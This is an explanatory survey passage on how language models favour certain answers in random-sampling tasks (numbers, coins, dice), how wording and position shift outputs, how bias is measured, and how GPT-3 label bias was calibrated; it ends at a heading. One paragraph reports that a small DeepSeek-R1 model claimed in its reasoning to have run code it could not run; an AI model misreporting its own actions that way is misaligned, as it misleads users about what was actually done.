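# Biases in language model outcomes: favoured answers and the effect of incidental wording

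## How a language model produces an outcome, and what counts as a bias

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can change their answers in response to changes in wording that should not matter. They also tend to give some answers more often than the task warrants. For example, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate runs. The model answered 42 in 78% of the runs, compared with the 1% expected from a uniform draw.

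Repeating an answer is not in itself a fault, since a model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the capital of France. We can call the repeated 42s a bias only if we know how the model arrives at an answer and what spread of answers it should have produced.

### From prompt to outcome

A language model is, strictly, a probability distribution over strings of text, as defined in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023). In practice, the model starts from a prompt and builds a string one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the complete context as the model's input, including the instruction, the formatting, the order of the fields and the list of permitted answers. All of this enters the computation, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same question will get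 the same probabilities in two different layouts.

From the prompt the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the operator sets. A random-number generator outside the network then draws one token according to these probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The network is deterministic apart from rounding, so the randomness comes from the draw.

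Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two candidate tokens, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are $e^{g/T}$, where $g$ is the gap between their logits and $T$ is the temperature. If "Heads" leads "Tails" by 1.73 on a coin-flip prompt, the model gives heads 85% of the time at temperature 1, about 70% at temperature 2, and about 97% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the program takes the top token. Raising the temperature weakens a preference but never reverses the order of two tokens, and if the gap is large, the split can stay far from even at every temperature the interface allows. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the gap was 14.75. Recovering the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface stops at 2.

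What a user cares about is the outcome, and many replies can amount to the same one. "Heads", "heads." and "The coin landed on heads" differ as strings and agree as outcomes. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write the probability of an outcome $y$, given a prompt $x$, as a sum over all the replies $w$ that express it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w:\,\phi(w)=y} P(w \mid x)$$

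The function $\phi$ assigns each reply to an outcome, with one category for replies that fit no other. The probabilities of these outcomes for a given prompt form the outcome distribution. Running the prompt many times and counting the replies in each category gives an estimate of this distribution.

For whole numbers, most of the sum can be computed directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, multiplied together the probabilities of the tokens that spell a number and the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the probability of 1 would include part of the probability of 17, because "17" also begins with "1". Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so Ansari added the two probabilities. The total is slightly too low because a model can also write 17 as "1" followed by "7".

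Ansari checked the method by asking Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, for a number from 1 to 30 and sampling 5,000 replies. The most common answer was 15, with a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Both figures cover only the replies that were a bare number, which made up about 15% of the total, and the most likely first word of a reply was "Sure". Published outcome distributions likewise often describe only the replies that came in the expected form.

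Temperature acts on tokens, so the most likely outcome at one temperature may not be the most likely at another. Suppose a reply about a coin flip opens with "Heads" with probability 0.3, with "It" (always continuing "landed on heads") with probability 0.3, and with "Tails" with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, heads has a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4. At temperature 0, every reply is tails, because "Tails" is the most likely first token.

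The probability of an outcome is harder still to calculate for reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer. In its default mode, Qwen3-0.6B opens a block of reasoning with probability 0.99965, so its response almost never begins with a number. The outcome depends on everything the model writes before the answer, and there are too many possible chains to add up. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) prints part of one chain, written in response to a request for a number from 1 to 100. It mentions 45 (from "45 RPM") and 73 (from a page number), rejects 42 as perhaps "too cliché", and ends with 43. For such models, the practical way to estimate the distribution is to sample many complete runs.

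### What training aims at

Developers first train a base model, whose only task is to predict text. They adjust the network to minimize the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose 60% of the sentences about a coin end in "heads" and the rest end in "tails". If the model gives "heads" probability $q$ and "tails" probability $1-q$, its average loss on that last word is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.6$. A perfectly trained base model would therefore reproduce the proportions in its training text.

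Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example instructions with good answers, then reward it for replies that people prefer. The example answers have a different distribution from ordinary text because their makers chose them to be helpful. The reward shifts the model's distribution further. Wagner and Abend point out that a model maximises a simple reward by putting all its probability on the single best-scoring reply, and that developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution. Post-training thus optimises the assistant's probabilities for a different goal from the base model's. In all 15 pairs that Ansari compared, the assistant chose numbers less evenly than its base model.

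### Three standards for the same distribution

"Bias" has no agreed meaning in this field. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that a unified definition exists and offers a provisional one, under which a system is biased to the extent that its output does not depend on its input. Formally, he defines bias as the inverse of the divergence between the distribution of outputs given a particular input and the distribution that ignores the input. By this measure, a system that answers "heads" to every input is infinitely biased. Resnik stresses that bias in this sense can be harmless, and he treats harm as a separate question that depends on norms.

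That neutrality is useful, but the definition misses the failure in the random-number case. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The output depends on the input as strongly as it can with two options, so the bias by Resnik's measure is close to its minimum. Both distributions are still wrong, but identifying that error requires a reference distribution to compare them with.

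Wagner and Abend's example of a biased coin shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time (they only require more than half). A model that continues a story about a toss should follow what people write, and people may write "heads" more often than the coin lands that way. Wagner and Abend call this the completion distribution. They call the coin's own 60/40 split the event distribution, and argue that the best way to get it is to ask the model to state the probabilities. If the model is asked to predict an unseen toss, it should say heads every time, and they call this case the response distribution. Always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, while mixing predictions 60/40 is right only 52% of the time. With $p$ as the share of heads predictions, accuracy is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

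Their categories do not closely match people's complaints about favoured outcomes, so it helps to group the standards by where the right answer comes from.

Some prompts determine the target distribution. For "Flip a fair coin", the target is 50/50, and for "pick a random number from 1 to 100", on any ordinary reading, it is 1% for each number. A departure from the target is then an error with a definite size, so these tasks are the cleanest tests of bias.

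In other cases the comparison is with frequencies, which can differ between the world and text. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text exactly would therefore get the usual colour of bananas wrong. Anyone who reports that a model over-produces an answer relative to "the real distribution" has to say whether they mean the distribution in the world or in text.

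The remaining standard is the reply a helpful assistant should give. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers whether the Earth is flat or round in proportion to popular belief. In about a tenth of conversations, it would assert that the Earth is flat, perhaps with full confidence. They use this example to argue against what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, the idea that a model's answers should reflect the spread of positions in a population. The objection seems right for settled factual questions, but it is weaker when the user wants the spread itself, such as a researcher using a model to simulate survey respondents.

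Wagner and Abend also suggest that some of what others call mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers, may correctly reproduce how people respond to questions. This can justify always giving the best-supported answer, but not repeatedly answering 42. Their argument for always choosing the most likely outcome applies when a reply can turn out right or wrong, and a coin flip made on request has no right answer. Any single reply of "heads" is acceptable, so the fault appears only across many replies.

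Open-ended requests fall between these cases. If a user asks for the name of a river, "the Nile" is a fine answer. If a thousand users ask and all get the Nile, some have reason to complain, but no one has specified how often the model should name other rivers. To claim bias, a researcher therefore has to choose a baseline, such as human answers, another model's answers or an even spread over a list.

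### Measuring the departure

Suppose a model flips a fair coin in 200 separate runs and gives 170 heads and 30 tails, which is close to what Jang and colleagues recorded for GPT-4o. Total variation distance (TV) compares the observed shares $P$ with the target $Q$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

For the coin, this is $\frac{1}{2}(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35$, so 35 of every 100 replies would have to change to restore the balance. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. TV from a uniform target over $N$ outcomes is at most $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.5 for a coin.

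Entropy measures spread without reference to a target:

$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Entropy measures how concentrated a model's outcomes are, but not whether they should be. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the 85/15 coin has about 0.61. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, whether it was asked to flip a coin or name the capital of France. Entropy is also the same for 85% heads as for 85% tails.

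A lopsided count can also arise by luck. The standard error of a share $p$ in $n$ trials, its typical random error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 3.5 percentage points for 200 flips of a fair coin. A fair coin will usually land between 43% and 57% heads, and 85% is almost ten standard errors above 50%. The chi-square test makes the same comparison for any number of outcomes. It adds up $(O-E)^2/E$ over the outcomes, where $O$ is the observed count and $E$ the expected count. For 170 heads in 200 flips, the sum is $70^2/100 + 70^2/100 = 98$. A fair coin would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

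A high chi-square is evidence that a departure is real, but it is a poor guide to the departure's size, because a huge sample can make a trivial lean highly significant. With 2,000 flips and the same 85% heads, chi-square would be 980, while total variation distance (TV) would still be 0.35.

TV is less reliable in small samples because chance unevenness can only increase it. A perfect generator drawing 200 numbers from 1 to 100 would have an average TV of about 0.27, compared with 0.03 for 200 flips of a perfect coin. At that sample size, a raw TV of 0.3 is therefore strong evidence of bias in a coin but almost no evidence of bias in a generator choosing among a hundred integers. Ansari avoids the problem by computing the probabilities directly from the model's full scores. Developers of closed models do not generally provide those scores, so outside researchers have to sample.

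### A favoured outcome and sensitivity to wording

Each of these measures describes a single prompt, so it can't show whether a model's lean depends on how the request is phrased. A model that gives heads 85% of the time for both "Flip a coin" and "Toss a coin" has a bias towards heads and no sensitivity to this change of verb. If a model instead gives heads 85% of the time for "Flip" and 15% for "Toss", it has no general bias, because the two wordings average to 50%, but the verb largely determines the answer.

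One can put a number on each property. Take the average of a model's outcome distributions over a set of wordings. The TV between that average and the target measures the bias, and the mean TV between the separate distributions and their average measures the sensitivity. The model with the steady lean scores 0.35 and 0, and the model that follows the verb scores 0 and 0.35. An experimenter who tried only "Flip a coin" would find a TV of 0.35 for both and could not tell them apart. (The second model is of course biased on each wording taken alone. To be free of both faults, a model has to hit the target every time.)

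Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) made a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, an early study of Meta's LLaMA models and a related model. Their "error" is the total variation distance (TV) between a model's distribution and the target. Their "variance" is the TV between the distributions a model produced when they changed the sample numbers in the prompt. Different samples from the same uniform distribution led to noticeably different outputs.

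How sensitive a model appears to be to its prompt also depends on what the experimenter varies. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as invented respondents, 50 times for each pairing of respondent and question. The answers had an average entropy of 0.145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so for most pairings GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer every time. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt barely raised the average, to 0.149. When the researchers instead shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the respondent, the average rose to 0.562.

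## Sampling tests with a known right distribution: numbers, coins and dice

For coin flips, die rolls and random numbers, the target distribution is known in advance. Researchers name it in the prompt, collect hundreds of answers and test whether they could plausibly have come from that distribution.

Experimenters can collect the answers in two ways. In independent calls, they run the same prompt afresh each time, such as a request for one random number, and take one answer per run, so no answer can affect another. In batch generation, the model writes a whole list in one reply, such as a table of 1,000 invented ages, and each number becomes part of the context for the next. The same model can do passably well in a batch and fail badly in independent calls.

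### Early results

Renda and colleagues compared independent draws with lists in 2023. They used LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Alpaca-7B, a version of the smallest one trained further to follow instructions. The models had to produce two-digit decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prompt contained up to ten genuine samples as examples. The researchers computed the probability of every possible answer directly for independent draws, and had the model write ten numbers in a row for lists.

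Independent draws came closer to the target distribution than lists did. The largest models had a low error when the prompt held enough examples, while lists longer than ten items made the smaller models concentrate on a few outputs. Renda and colleagues did not claim that independent draws are better in general, because list results depend on many more settings. They generated their lists at a temperature of 0.8 with a repetition penalty, but assumed a temperature of 1 and no penalty for the independent draws.

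In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked chat models to flip a single coin. Meta's Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. It gave tails only at temperature 1.5, in about 3% of replies. At temperature 1, GPT-4 gave heads 89% of the time, GPT-3.5 90% and a small Qwen model from Alibaba 81%.

### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger test of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 distributions. The simplest were a weighted coin that should land on 1 in 70% of flips, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the normal distribution (the bell curve). The hardest included several with heavy tails, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. For each distribution, a model had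 to produce 1,000 numbers in one reply and another 1,000 in independent calls, at temperature 1 and without running code.

Zhao and colleagues used the chi-square test for distributions over separate values, such as the coin, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for continuous ones. The KS test compares the model's 1,000 numbers with 1,000 from an ordinary random-number generator. It calculates the share of each set at or below every value $x$ and records the largest gap between the two shares. If both sets came from the same distribution, a gap above about 7.3 percentage points would occur less than 1% of the time. A model passed if its result was not that unlikely.

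In batch generation, GPT-4o did best, passing six of 15 tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed three, and three models passed none. The median was one pass, or 7%. In independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed no tests, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the weighted coin.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers were from the right distribution, using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that the numbers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A model that always answered 0.5 when it should spread its answers evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.02 on this task in a batch and 0.16 in independent calls. For the weighted coin, the distance is the difference between the model's share of 1s and the correct share. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.32 in independent calls, about what a model would score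 by always answering 1.

Zhao and colleagues reran GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, but this made little difference. In independent calls, the only pass came from GPT-4o on one distribution at 1.2. At that temperature, some of its batch replies were gibberish.

They also conclude that the fit worsens steadily as distributions get more complex, but their results support this only in part. When sampling in batches, the models passed 11 of 33 tests on the three simplest distributions, 1 of 44 on the four of medium complexity and 6 of 88 on the eight most complex. (The text says that no model passed the Cauchy or chi-square distributions, both in the hardest group, but the results table shows one pass for each.) The average Wasserstein distance rises from group to group, but it is measured in the distribution's own units, so a widely spread distribution gives a larger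 number for the same relative error. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean and the true distance to it is infinite, so any finite figure depends on which reference numbers the generator happened to draw.

The gap between batches and independent calls is much harder to dispute, because it appears for nearly every model that passed any test. It raises the question of what a model gains from seeing its earlier answers.

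### How earlier answers correct a list

Suppose a model gives heads 85% of the time when it flips once. In a list, its previous flip is part of the context, so suppose it switches sides 80% of the time. The long-run share of heads, $h$, then has to satisfy

$$h = 0.2h + 0.8(1-h)$$

which gives $h = 0.5$. The first flip still leans towards heads, but the list as a whole balances. A test of proportions would find nothing wrong with it, even though anyone could predict the next flip correctly 80% of the time.

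Real models behave much like this. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for 20 flips in one reply, over 94% of the sequences began with heads. Yet at high temperatures most models averaged only slightly more than four heads in every eight flips. A fair coin switches between heads and tails 3.5 times in eight flips on average, but most of the models switched about five times. Llama 3 opened 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads.

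Van Koevering and Kleinberg then fitted a regression to predict the eighth flip from the seven before it. The mean squared error for a fair coin is 0.25, because past flips don't help predict the next one. Earlier research had found an error slightly above 0.24 for sequences that people made up. Most of the models had lower errors than that, so their flips were more predictable than people's. The excess switching also appeared when the prompt asked for odd and even die rolls, or for patients assigned at random to treatment or control. But it depended on how the model wrote the list. Llama 3 switched sides 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters and 38% when it ran them together.

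Very short lists are enough to produce a correction. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of different lengths and pooled 40 lists at each length. The figures are total variation distances (TV) from the target:

| Items per list | Even spread over 1–5 | Fair coin | Uneven spread over five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
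| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

These scores are too good for random draws. Forty lists of two flips make 80 flips, and 80 flips of a real coin typically miss an even split by four or five percentage points. Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o wrote the items in almost the same order in ten separate lists of 20, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between lists. The model was composing a list with the right proportions, which is closer to describing the distribution than to sampling from it.

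Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, separated the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of writing one long reply by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a digit from 0 to 9 in separate calls and pasting earlier answers into each new prompt. With all the earlier answers in the prompt, the digits were reasonably even, though the model tended to avoid recent ones. With only the latest answer, the digits were strongly biased and mostly switched between 7 and the low numbers 1 and 2. A plausible reason is that the model needs only the previous answer to avoid an immediate repeat, but needs the full history to favour digits that have appeared less often.

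### Why long lists go wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer lists fit the target distribution better, as they should if seeing earlier draws helps the model. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 numbers drawn from the bell curve and the weighted coin. As the lists grew longer, the distance from the target fell at first and then rose, most clearly beyond 1,000 numbers.

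Their explanation is that errors build up. During training, a model continues existing text, but in a long list it continues its own output, so an early quirk becomes part of the pattern that later numbers follow. Zhao and colleagues split the error into a "correction gain" and a "drift". They define drift as the rise in error from the best point on the curve, so it measures how much worse long lists got but doesn't show why.

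Gu and colleagues saw one way this can happen. In some batches of 1,024 digits, the values repeated every ten places. If the repeating block contains two 7s and no 3, a hundred repetitions still give 20% 7s and no 3s, whereas chance errors in independent draws would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Such repetition would explain why the error stops falling. For the error to grow, the block would also have to move further from the right distribution as the list went on, and neither study tested that. Models also lost count in long batches and returned the wrong number of values.

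Zhao and colleagues report a slight upward drift in independent calls too, and treat it as a related effect. This is hard to accept, because an independent call contains nothing from the other calls, so its result cannot depend on how many were made. Chance, or a change in the online service during the run, is a more likely cause.

The two studies' evidence on batches does not necessarily contradict the 2023 result, in which independent draws beat lists. The prompts of Renda and colleagues contained up to ten genuine samples, so even their independent draws had a sequence to continue. Most of their models were also base models, which tend to spread their answers more evenly than assistants do. Gu and colleagues found that the first and second values of each batch did not follow the target distribution either. This fits the idea that a model does well in a batch only once it has some earlier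 answers to balance.

### Favoured numbers

Independent calls show which outcomes a model favours when it cannot see its earlier answers and balance them. Besides often answering 42, GPT-4o favours particular answers in other formats. In 200 calls per format, Jang and colleagues found that it gave 7 in 97% of requests for an integer from 1 to 10, G in 47% of requests for a letter and heads in 85% of coin flips. Its answers to requests for a decimal between 0 and 1 all lay between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

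When GPT-4o is told not to give its favourite answer, it favours another. After "Do not pick 42", it never gave 42, but it gave 37 in 52% of calls. With 7 forbidden, it gave 3 in 71%. Its letter choices were more spread out. With G forbidden, the new favourite was K, at 15.5%. The bias therefore extends beyond one famous number, since the model also chooses very unevenly among the remaining answers.

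Jang and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 test on five other models, again with 200 calls each:

| Model | Most common number | Share of calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A perfect generator would give about 87 different numbers in 200 draws, and its most common number would usually make up about 3% of them. GPT-5.4 comes much closer to this than the other models, but still falls well short. On a fair coin, however, it split roughly 70/30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time. Gemini 3 Flash split 55/45, which is within the range of chance for 200 flips, so a model can do well on coin flips and still give the same number in nine out of ten requests.

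The favoured number depends on the range as well as the model. For *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 calls to six models, with 100 calls for each combination of model, range, temperature and prompt language. The usual favourites were 3 for the range 1 to 5, 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 42, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. The models almost never chose the ends of a range. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 7 in about 80% of all requests for a number from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 had the widest spread for 1 to 100 and were the only models to choose numbers below 20 or above 90, though rarely.

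When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini each kept giving the same number at a temperature of 0.1, but gave several different ones at 2.0. The answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 barely changed over the same temperature range. The language of the prompt also shifted some favourite answers.

### When position decides

Models sometimes favour a position in the prompt rather than a particular value. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly from the set "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models chose "up" most often. When the researchers reordered the set as "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right". The favourite was third in the first list, and the favourites were third and fourth in the second. An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that the models favour a direction.

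The same study shows what such a lean could cost. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers, A to D, to inspect. The prompt asked for equal probabilities and gave the reason: an attacker who adapts could exploit any pattern. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ receives, the attacker does best to target the least-watched server, and succeeds with probability

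$$1-\min_i p_i$$

Inspecting A, B, C and D equally often would limit an attacker's success rate to 75%. In 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70% of the time, B about 30%, and A or D almost never. An attacker who knew this would succeed 99.9% of the time. The rate would also be 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

This test is useful because the server labels, unlike 7 or 42, have no obvious cultural appeal. However, it can't distinguish a bias towards the letters B and C from a bias towards the middle of a list, because Gu and colleagues kept the servers in alphabetical order.

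### Comparison with people

People are also bad at picking random numbers, and they share many of the models' favourites. Coronado-Blázquez cites a poll of about 9,000 American college students in which 7 was a strong favourite among the numbers from 1 to 10. He also cites a YouTube survey in which 200,000 participants chose a number from 1 to 100. They favoured numbers containing a 7, such as 7, 37, 73 and 77, and tended to avoid multiples of ten. Both polls were informal, so they are better evidence of which numbers people favour than of how strongly they favour them.

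The survey also asked participants which number they thought others would choose least, and they said 73 and 37. People seem to choose these numbers because they feel unusual, but so many people feel this way that the numbers become common choices. GPT-5.4's favourite, 73, and GPT-4o's second choice, 37, fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.2's favourite, 1, does not.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite earlier research in which about 80% of the coin-flip sequences that people invented began with heads. At temperature 1, most of the models they tested began with heads more often than that. The human figure comes from the first flip of a sequence, so it is only a rough benchmark for models that flip once. People also switch between heads and tails too often, about 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from a fair coin, and the models often switched even more.

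The resemblance to people weakens when the wording changes. People begin with heads 87% of the time if the instructions mention heads first, and 67% if they mention tails first. With 20 flips at temperature 1.5, the Qwen model shifted in the opposite direction, beginning 47% of its sequences with heads when the prompt put heads first and 91% when it put tails first. GPT-3.5 shifted in the same direction as people, from 76% to 50%. Models may well have learned human habits from text, but a model that resembles people on average can still respond differently to a change in the prompt.

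### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering made the final number only a little more random in the models tested. Each token of reasoning is drawn at random, so two runs soon diverge and could in principle end in different numbers. But Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Gemini models failed tests of uniformity even after long chains of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 did worse and answered 42 every time when it had to choose from 1 to 100.

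The reasoning that Coronado-Blázquez collected from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that randomness is lost when the model picks its final number. The reasoning varied a great deal from run to run, but the last step often returned to a familiar number. In about half the runs, the model proposed turning a random word into a number, for instance by counting its letters. In about 60% it proposed a physical process such as dice or coins, and in a similar share it suggested Python's random-number function. It often wrote that it had run the code, although it could not. After considering as many as 40 numbers, it frequently abandoned the procedure and settled on whatever number seemed natural. The number in its final reply often differed from the one it had settled on in its reasoning.

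Experiments that supply the randomness help to show where models go wrong. Gu and colleagues put a genuinely random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked Qwen3 models to use it. To choose one of seven colours, for example, a model can divide the interval into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and pick the colour whose part contains the number. Models with 4 billion parameters or more produced digits that passed the chi-square test, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the KS test on a bell curve. Given the code for a random-number algorithm and a seed (its starting value), the 4-billion-parameter model worked out the correct digit 93% of the time without running the code.

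When the models had to generate their own seed, they favoured the same answers again. The larger models could do the arithmetic that converts a uniform draw into the required distribution, so the difficulty is in producing the uniform draw.

Letting a model run code doesn't always solve the problem. Gemini models with a code tool correctly called Python's random-number function, but the results repeated from call to call. Gu and colleagues suspect that the tool started each session from the same seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro reliably followed an instruction to take the seed from the current time, which fixed the repetition, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line.

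### What a failed test means

A request to "pick a random number" can mean "imitate a person picking one", and 7 is a reasonable response to that. This reading may explain some of the results in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, whose prompt said only "Give me a random number between 1 and X". It explains much less elsewhere, because models also failed when Jang and colleagues asked for a uniform choice, when Zhao and colleagues named the distribution and its parameters, and when the patrol prompt explained why the probabilities had to be equal.

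When the target distribution is uneven, a model might instead misread the request as asking for a prediction, which would explain why GPT-4o always gave the more likely of two options. This can't explain 200 identical answers when the target distribution is even, because no option is more likely than another.

Another objection is that large samples make even trivial deviations statistically significant, so the tiny p-values that Gu and colleagues report, some below $10^{-300}$, do not measure the size of the biases.

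This objection does little to weaken the main findings. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a continuous distribution failed only if its cumulative shares differed from the correct ones by more than about 7 percentage points somewhere, which would matter for most uses. They also repeated the analysis at the 5% and 0.5% significance levels, and the pass rates for independent calls did not change. Jang and colleagues measured even larger errors, of tens of percentage points.

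A list can pass the chi-square and KS tests without being random, because both tests ignore the order of its answers and assume that each draw is independent of the rest. A list that alternates heads and tails 500 times would get a perfect score on a chi-square test. The batch pass rates, though low, may therefore overstate how well the models sample, because they include lists with the right proportions even when the next number is predictable.

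## Token probabilities of fixed answers: letters, positions and common words

Sampling can show that a preference exists, but it measures very strong and very weak preferences poorly. Two hundred identical answers could come from a model that gives that answer 98.5% or 99.9999% of the time. If the developer exposes the model's probabilities, a researcher can list the permitted answers and read the probability of each from a single run. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer B 30% of the time and got 200 As. The gap between the two logits corresponded to a probability of about 4 in 10 million for B.

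Gu and colleagues read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 in this way. They turned off the reasoning of OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model, and asked it to draw a digit at random, with each digit equally likely. The digit 3 had a probability of 69%, 7 had 15% and 1 had 0.02%, so sampling would take about 5,000 calls to produce a single 1. Gu and colleagues rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to 100%, as is usual with this method, so the figures do not show how often the model would begin its reply with a digit.

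### Three biases in GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this kind, looked at GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 was a base model, so users usually showed it a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by an unlabelled one. The model's answer was the label with the higher probability of coming next.

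The order of the examples could greatly affect accuracy. The smallest version of GPT-3 in the study labelled 88.5% of new reviews correctly when given one pair of example reviews, but only 51.3%, barely better than guessing, when the order of the pair was reversed. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced this instability to three biases.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to repeat the answers that appear most often in the prompt's examples. It also affects tasks without fixed labels. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples per prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.

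Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example had more effect than the three before it.

Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a category had a correlation of 0.67 with the name's frequency on the web, which is suggestive but based on only 14 names. Unlike the other two biases, this one appears even when the prompt contains no examples.

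### Dividing out the bias

These biases often shift a model's probability for an answer in the same direction across all inputs, while leaving the inputs ranked in roughly the right order. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews, but the probability was higher still for most positive reviews. Raising the threshold from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Finding the right threshold is difficult without a set of labelled reviews.

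Zhao, Wallace and colleagues estimated it by running the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided the probability $p_i$ of each label on a real input by its probability $c_i$ on the empty one. Rescaled to add up to 1, the corrected probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i/c_i}{\sum_j p_j/c_j}$$

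Suppose the model gives a lukewarm review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing these by the probabilities it gives with no review, 61.8% and 38.2%, produces 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, which rescale to 46% and 54%. The answer changes to "Negative" because the model gives "Positive" a lower probability with this review than with no review.

The correction produced its largest gain for GPT-3 in sorting the encyclopedia entries, raising the largest version's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% with no examples in the prompt. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

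The method relies on the empty input being neutral, and many inputs that look empty are not neutral. In the film-review task, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, but to 79.4% with "the man." and 79.3% with a string of gibberish. According to *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), correcting with "N/A" left the open model GPT-J leaning slightly towards the positive label, and longer strings of "N/A" made it lean further. Random English words did not have this effect.

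*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a further problem with this correction in tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so a higher probability for the label meaning that one follows from the other is partly justified. The correction counts this as bias and penalises that label on every real input.

### Competing wordings

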